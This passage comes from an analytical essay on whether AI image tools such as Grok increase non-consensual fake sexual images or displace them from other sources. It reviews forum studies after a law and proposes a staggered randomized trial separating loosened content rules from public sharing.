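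Better AI tools probably caused much of the growth. The synthetic controls can't account for them, because a new image generator would increase posts in a section for AI-made images but not in one for ordinary photos. The timing also points to another cause, since posts on Website A began to diverge from the control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline for online safety rules that month, but steady growth in AI use could produce the same pattern.

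The study's data also end in September 2025, before much enforcement. The law gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing images on request, and the study found no evidence that the three forums were taking images down. The results therefore show what happened when a law passed and one site closed, and stricter enforcement might have had more effect.

This evidence applies best to committed users. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86% asked strangers to make fake sexual images, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. The posters may have lacked the tools or skill to make the images themselves, but they looked for a volunteer instead of giving up. If they had used Grok, many of their images would probably have replaced ones they could have gotten elsewhere.

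Someone who makes a single request on X while scrolling past a photo may differ from a user of a dedicated forum. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, people who appeared only once accounted for 44% of the confirmed cases. If all the repeat requesters would have gone elsewhere and none of the others would have, the marginal effect would be 44% of the cases. Both assumptions are extreme, and some people who appeared once may have made other requests outside the sample. But the calculation illustrates how the marginal effect depends on who the users are, which is why a study of dedicated forums can't be used to determine the effect of a button on a social network.

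### A trial that would separate the three

A company could observe all four cells of the two-by-two table by changing its rules and its sharing features separately. It should choose a low-risk restriction, such as one on crude satire of politicians, since it would be wrong to randomly expose people to more sexual images of themselves. The trial could work like this:

1. **Form four groups.** The company randomly assigns communities or regions to the old rules or the looser ones, and separately to private answers or public ones. Some get neither change, some get one and some get both.
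2. **Stagger the start.** Communities switch in several waves, a few weeks apart and in random order. News about the feature can then affect every group at once without looking like an effect of the change.
3. **Keep the model fixed.** The company uses one version throughout, with the same filters except for the restriction under test.
4. **Log every request.** The records include refusals, whether the user made such requests before the trial, and where each output appeared.
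5. **Follow people off the platform.** Volunteers report which other tools they use. Surveys and helplines record harm to people who appear in outputs, including those who have never used the service.

Each step addresses a question that the existing studies leave open. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the rules from the effect of sharing, and shows how much of the change depends on the two together. The logs show whether requests come from existing users asking more often or from new users, and they include the refused requests that were missing from the studies of Grok. Reports about other tools show how much of the increase comes from people switching from those tools. Outside researchers should check the logs and publish their plan in advance, because the company has an interest in which cause is blamed.

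For the most harmful outputs, a company that already plans to tighten restrictions everywhere could stagger the change. But removing a chatbot companion can itself cause distress, so for companions the effects of tightening are a poor guide to the effects of loosening. This is much less of a problem when the harm falls on strangers in photos, who have no attachment to the feature.

The trial would need about four times as many communities to detect a combined effect as a two-group trial would need to detect an effect of the same size, because it estimates the combined effect less precisely. The combined effect may be larger than either effect alone, as in the invented example, which would make it easier to detect.

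Public outputs can harm people in other groups, so researchers should count each harm under the group the request came from. They can trace the request through the company's logs or a hidden mark in the image.
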